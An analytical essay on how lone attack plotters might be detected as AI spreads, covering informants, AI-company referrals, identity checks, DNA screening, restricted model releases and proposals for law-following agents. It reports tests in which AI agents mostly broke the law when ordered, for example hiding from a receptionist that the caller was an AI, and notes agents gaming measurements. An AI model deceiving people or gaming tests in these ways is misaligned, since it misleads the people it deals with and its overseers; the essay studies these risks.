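*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that in espionage AI will instead raise the value of human sources. Mulligan is a RAND researcher who used to work for the CIA, and the views are his own.

His main reason is that AI makes surveillance and interception cheap for everybody, so they no longer give one country much of an advantage over another. This makes information that only a person can obtain more valuable. He compares this with betting on horses, where judgement regained its value once every serious gambler had the same statistics. AI can also flood intelligence agencies with false material. If a government hid every real phone call among ten fakes, a source inside the government might know which calls were real. As people lose trust in electronic messages, information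 handed over in person becomes more reliable by comparison.

Mulligan is writing about foreign governments, which employ many people who know secrets. He accepts that human sources lose value overall when fewer people have access to the information, and a lone plotter may be the only person who has it. His argument is therefore a good reason to keep informants inside organisations such as Boko Haram's factions, but not to expect them to find lone plotters. Police also have reason to be wary of what informants tell them, because Mulligan expects AI to help dishonest sources invent convincing reports and forge evidence for them.

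### Tips from people who notice

Relatives and friends can expose a plotter even if they never helped him. The *Bombing Alone* study found that they often know what he intends, yet tips from family account for very few of the foiled jihadist plots in START's data. The two sources cover different sets of cases, but they suggest that much of what people know never reaches anyone who could act on it.

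Some relatives don't take a plotter's talk seriously. Others may be afraid of what the police will do to someone they love. A helpline, or a local team that can assess a threat and arrange treatment, gives relatives a way to act without reporting a crime. Funding these services seems a promising way to stop lone plotters, as long as the plotters still confide in people and not only in chatbots.

### Records that lead to a person

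An AI company can act while a plotter is still asking questions. The Tumbler Ridge case suggests that referral to the police needs the most improvement. Improving it means paying for staff who can judge threats, a known contact in the police, and officers with time to follow up.

Those staff need to know about the groups as well as the technology. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) compares how jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilistic networks make images and videos with AI, and finds that the same capability can carry very different risks depending on who uses it. A reviewer who looks only at the request may therefore misjudge the risk.

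Identity checks rarely reveal a plotter by themselves, since someone planning a first attack may have a valid passport and a clean record. They are more useful once a company has noticed something suspicious. An identity check might have linked the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account to the one OpenAI had banned. With a verified name, the police would also know whom to visit. But users would lose their anonymity, which matters to dissidents and to people who ask about illness or abuse.

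Companies that rent out computing power could check customers who want enough of it to run the largest open-weight models. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI hardware is easier to regulate than other parts of AI because it can be detected and counted, and comes from a few suppliers. These checks would not affect smaller models, which run on ordinary machines.

Checking the user may not be enough when an AI agent acts for them. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) explains that websites have usually attributed actions to whoever logged in. An agent may log in once and then take thousands of actions, direct other agents or work for several people at once. Tang and Saadé want records of who authorised an agent, what it was allowed to do, where it ran and how its settings changed. They also want services to be able to withdraw an agent's permission if it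 starts to behave differently.

An identifier that an AI agent carries from one service to another could show who is responsible for the agent. If the agent tried to hire a stranger for an errand, the hiring platform could check the identifier and turn away agents without one. Plotters would then take a greater risk by hiring strangers in place of accomplices. These measures are still proposals and have no record of stopping plots. They would probably help investigators reconstruct a plot more often than they would warn of one.

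Payment controls work best against people who move large sums, such as the hackers who robbed Binance. Cheap attacks are much harder to notice this way because few lone actors try to raise extra money, and one who pays for everything from his wages gives his bank little reason to report him.

### Materials that a plotter has to obtain

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Several of the largest agreed on a common procedure in 2009. European Union law restricts sales to the public of chemicals that can be made into explosives, and sellers must report suspicious purchases.

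Suppliers can screen orders no matter how few people are in the plot or which AI model advised them, so screening is one of the few defences that open-weight models do not weaken much. It does not work against a coup or most cyberattacks, because those plotters need nothing that suppliers screen.

None of the foiled plots that Strom and colleagues collected first came to light through a report of a stockpile. Controls on materials may still have prevented attacks, because someone who gave up when he could not buy what he needed would not appear in the data. For the same reason, it is hard to prove that screening DNA orders works, and there is little public evidence of how often DNA companies have stopped anyone dangerous. The main argument for screening is that a biological attack needs materials, and few people have a legitimate reason to order the dangerous ones.

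### Limits on the strongest models

A company can also keep a capability from unidentified plotters by not releasing it. Anthropic tried several versions of this in 2026, starting with the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and then, in June, the public release of Claude Fable 5 with safeguards.

Fable's deployment then stopped for at least a week, and the Trump administration said it could resume once Anthropic had fixed a flaw in the safeguards. In *AI #173*, Mowshowitz argued that the flaw could not be fixed. He reasoned that a model able to write secure code can also recognise insecure code, so no filter can separate defensive from offensive skill without making the model worse at programming.

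By November Anthropic was offering the same underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A filter cannot always distinguish a defender from an attacker by the request alone, so access to Mythos 5.2 depended on who the customer was and what they wanted it for.

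On 30 November, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that chief executive Dario Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that he may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

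The pause on release matters more for plots by outsiders, because it keeps new abilities from the whole public, including people who have told nobody what they intend. It does not remove models already in use or bind other companies. Amodei wants the law to address these limits. In June he called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he also wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of employees.

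Such evaluators would also matter for insider plots, because outsiders cannot easily see what a company's staff and chosen customers do with a model it has not released to the public.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Under the law-following AI proposal, agents would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The law currently places duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, says that telling an AI to follow the law is therefore a bit like telling a cow to. O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without legal rights, and require the people who develop or use them to make sure they comply.

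The proposal to require AI agents to follow the law is firmest about their use in government. An agency would have to show that an agent follows the law before giving it a job in which abuse could endanger life or liberty. Congress could void official acts by agents that had not passed such a test. Government agents could also refuse to deal with agents that lack a certified identifier, and government computers could use chips that run only certified agents. For private users, the proposal relies more on liability after harm occurs and leaves open how much advance testing would be justified.

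These rules would restore some of the protection that comes from officials who refuse, but copies of one model are a poor substitute for many different people. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 officials, each with an independent 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is about 1%. If 20 copies of a model replaced them, and the model refused such orders 95% of the time, the chance could be as high as 5%, because the copies would tend to obey or refuse together. If the order needed three unrelated models to obey, each with the same refusal rate, the chance would fall to about 0.01% as long as their failures were independent. A government that wants this protection should avoid relying on a single model.

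Current models are far from reliable at obeying the law. The Aithos Foundation put AI agents in simulated businesses and gave them instructions that would break European law if followed, such as hiding from a dental receptionist that the caller was an AI. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that the agents stayed within the law in 31% of runs on average. Telling them to obey the law, and giving them its text and examples of breaches, raised this to 44%. The best model reached about 70%.

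Readers of the results objected that the agents had received contradictory orders and had not broken the law on their own initiative. That contradiction makes the tests useful here, since a plotter's orders would also conflict with the developer's rules. But most models would probably refuse a violent crime more often than a breach of privacy law. In the same tests, models broke their own developers' usage policies in 2% to 79% of runs, so most developers could evidently do much better.

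An agent's good score on a test of legality might also be misleading. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers it an open question whether developers can make agents treat the law as a duty instead of a set of penalties to avoid. Agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving its purpose, and they might do the same on this test.

Even a perfectly obedient agent would need to know what the law requires, and people disagree about that. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records a debate over whether an agent should follow a statute's words or its purpose. One answer is to predict what a court would decide, but some questions about presidential power never reach a court. If a single judge's ruling governed all agents, one mistake could spread through the whole government at once.

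*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that perfect obedience to the law could become practical and still be socially undesirable. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found that language models already refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules. Under an authoritarian government, agents that follow the law could block resistance and report dissidents.

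The proposal is mainly about having agents refuse requests, rather than report users. A mistaken refusal usually wastes some of an innocent user's time, although the workshop's participants noted that it could also be discriminatory, for instance if an agent had learned that men commit more violent crime and refused a man's request but not a woman's. A mistaken report could send the police to an innocent user's home, so adding a duty to report would require much stronger evidence that agents judge people accurately.

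For plots by outsiders, the main objection is that the plotters can choose models outside the rules. Open-weight models complied in at most 39% of runs in the Aithos tests, even with the full instructions, and their users can train them to comply less. Certified chips might bring some of these models under the rules, but only if manufacturers and governments adopted them widely. Law-following AI works better against abuse by presidents and officials, who would normally have to use government systems.

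### A few plotters among a billion users

More than a billion people use AI, and only a tiny number of them are planning an attack. An automated screen alone would therefore flag mostly innocent people, as the earlier calculation showed, but human review can considerably reduce the share of innocent people among those flagged.

Suppose that 500 of a billion users are planning serious violence in a given year. An automated screen flags 90% of them, and one in 10,000 of everyone else, which makes 450 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Trained reviewers then pass on 80% of the plotters and 1% of the others. The police receive 1,360 reports, of which 360 are right. The results change sharply if one of the invented numbers is different:

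| Assumption | Reports to police | Plotters among them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,360 | 360 | 26% |
| The screen flags one innocent user in 1,000 | 10,360 | 360 | 3.5% |
| Only 50 users are plotters | 1,036 | 36 | 3.5% |

At half an hour for each review and 40 hours for each police inquiry, the first case would need a modest staff of about 28 reviewers and 30 officers for a year. The second would need around 280 reviewers and 230 officers to find the same 360 people. Lowering the rate of false alarms at the start therefore matters a great deal, even if it means missing a few more plotters.

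The first case is probably too hopeful. The screen flags the innocent people whose conversations look most dangerous, so reviewers may wrongly refer more than 1% of them to the police. Besides taking hours of work, the screening would subject a thousand innocent people to a police inquiry, in some countries by a force that might mistreat them. Others might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts they would never act on.

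Screening works better when fewer innocent people pass through it. Suppose there is one plotter among 50,000 customers of DNA companies, and the screen is as accurate as the one above. It would flag about five innocent customers and would probably catch the plotter, so about 15% of its alerts would be right before any human review. Among the billion AI users, less than 0.5% of alerts would be right. Mulligan makes a similar point about catching spies. A security service cannot investigate everyone who drops litter in a city, but it can investigate litter dropped by someone it already suspects. A tip from a relative similarly lets the police investigate one person instead of screening a billion.

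### What each view would fund first

People who think AI agents remove the need for accomplices would first keep the strongest models away from outsiders and require AI agents in government to follow the law. They would spend less on informants because they expect fewer people to inform on. Those worried mainly about coups would also fund evaluators inside AI companies.

If plots are increasingly exposed through AI companies, funding should go first to the reviewers, police contacts and local teams who handle alerts, including teams that can visit someone who has committed no crime. Identity checks and agent identifiers would come next, so that records can be traced to a person. Supporters of this view also have reason to fund checks on rented computing power, because their approach fails if plotters move to unmonitored models.

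Those who expect human help to stay scarce would keep paying for informants and undercover officers, and would concentrate on organisations that have members, money and patience. Payment controls are more useful for that than for finding a lone attacker. They would also fund the screening of DNA and other materials, since they expect practical work to remain the hardest part of a biological attack. People who hold the first view also have reason to fund this screening, because suppliers may be among the last people a lone plotter still has to deal with.
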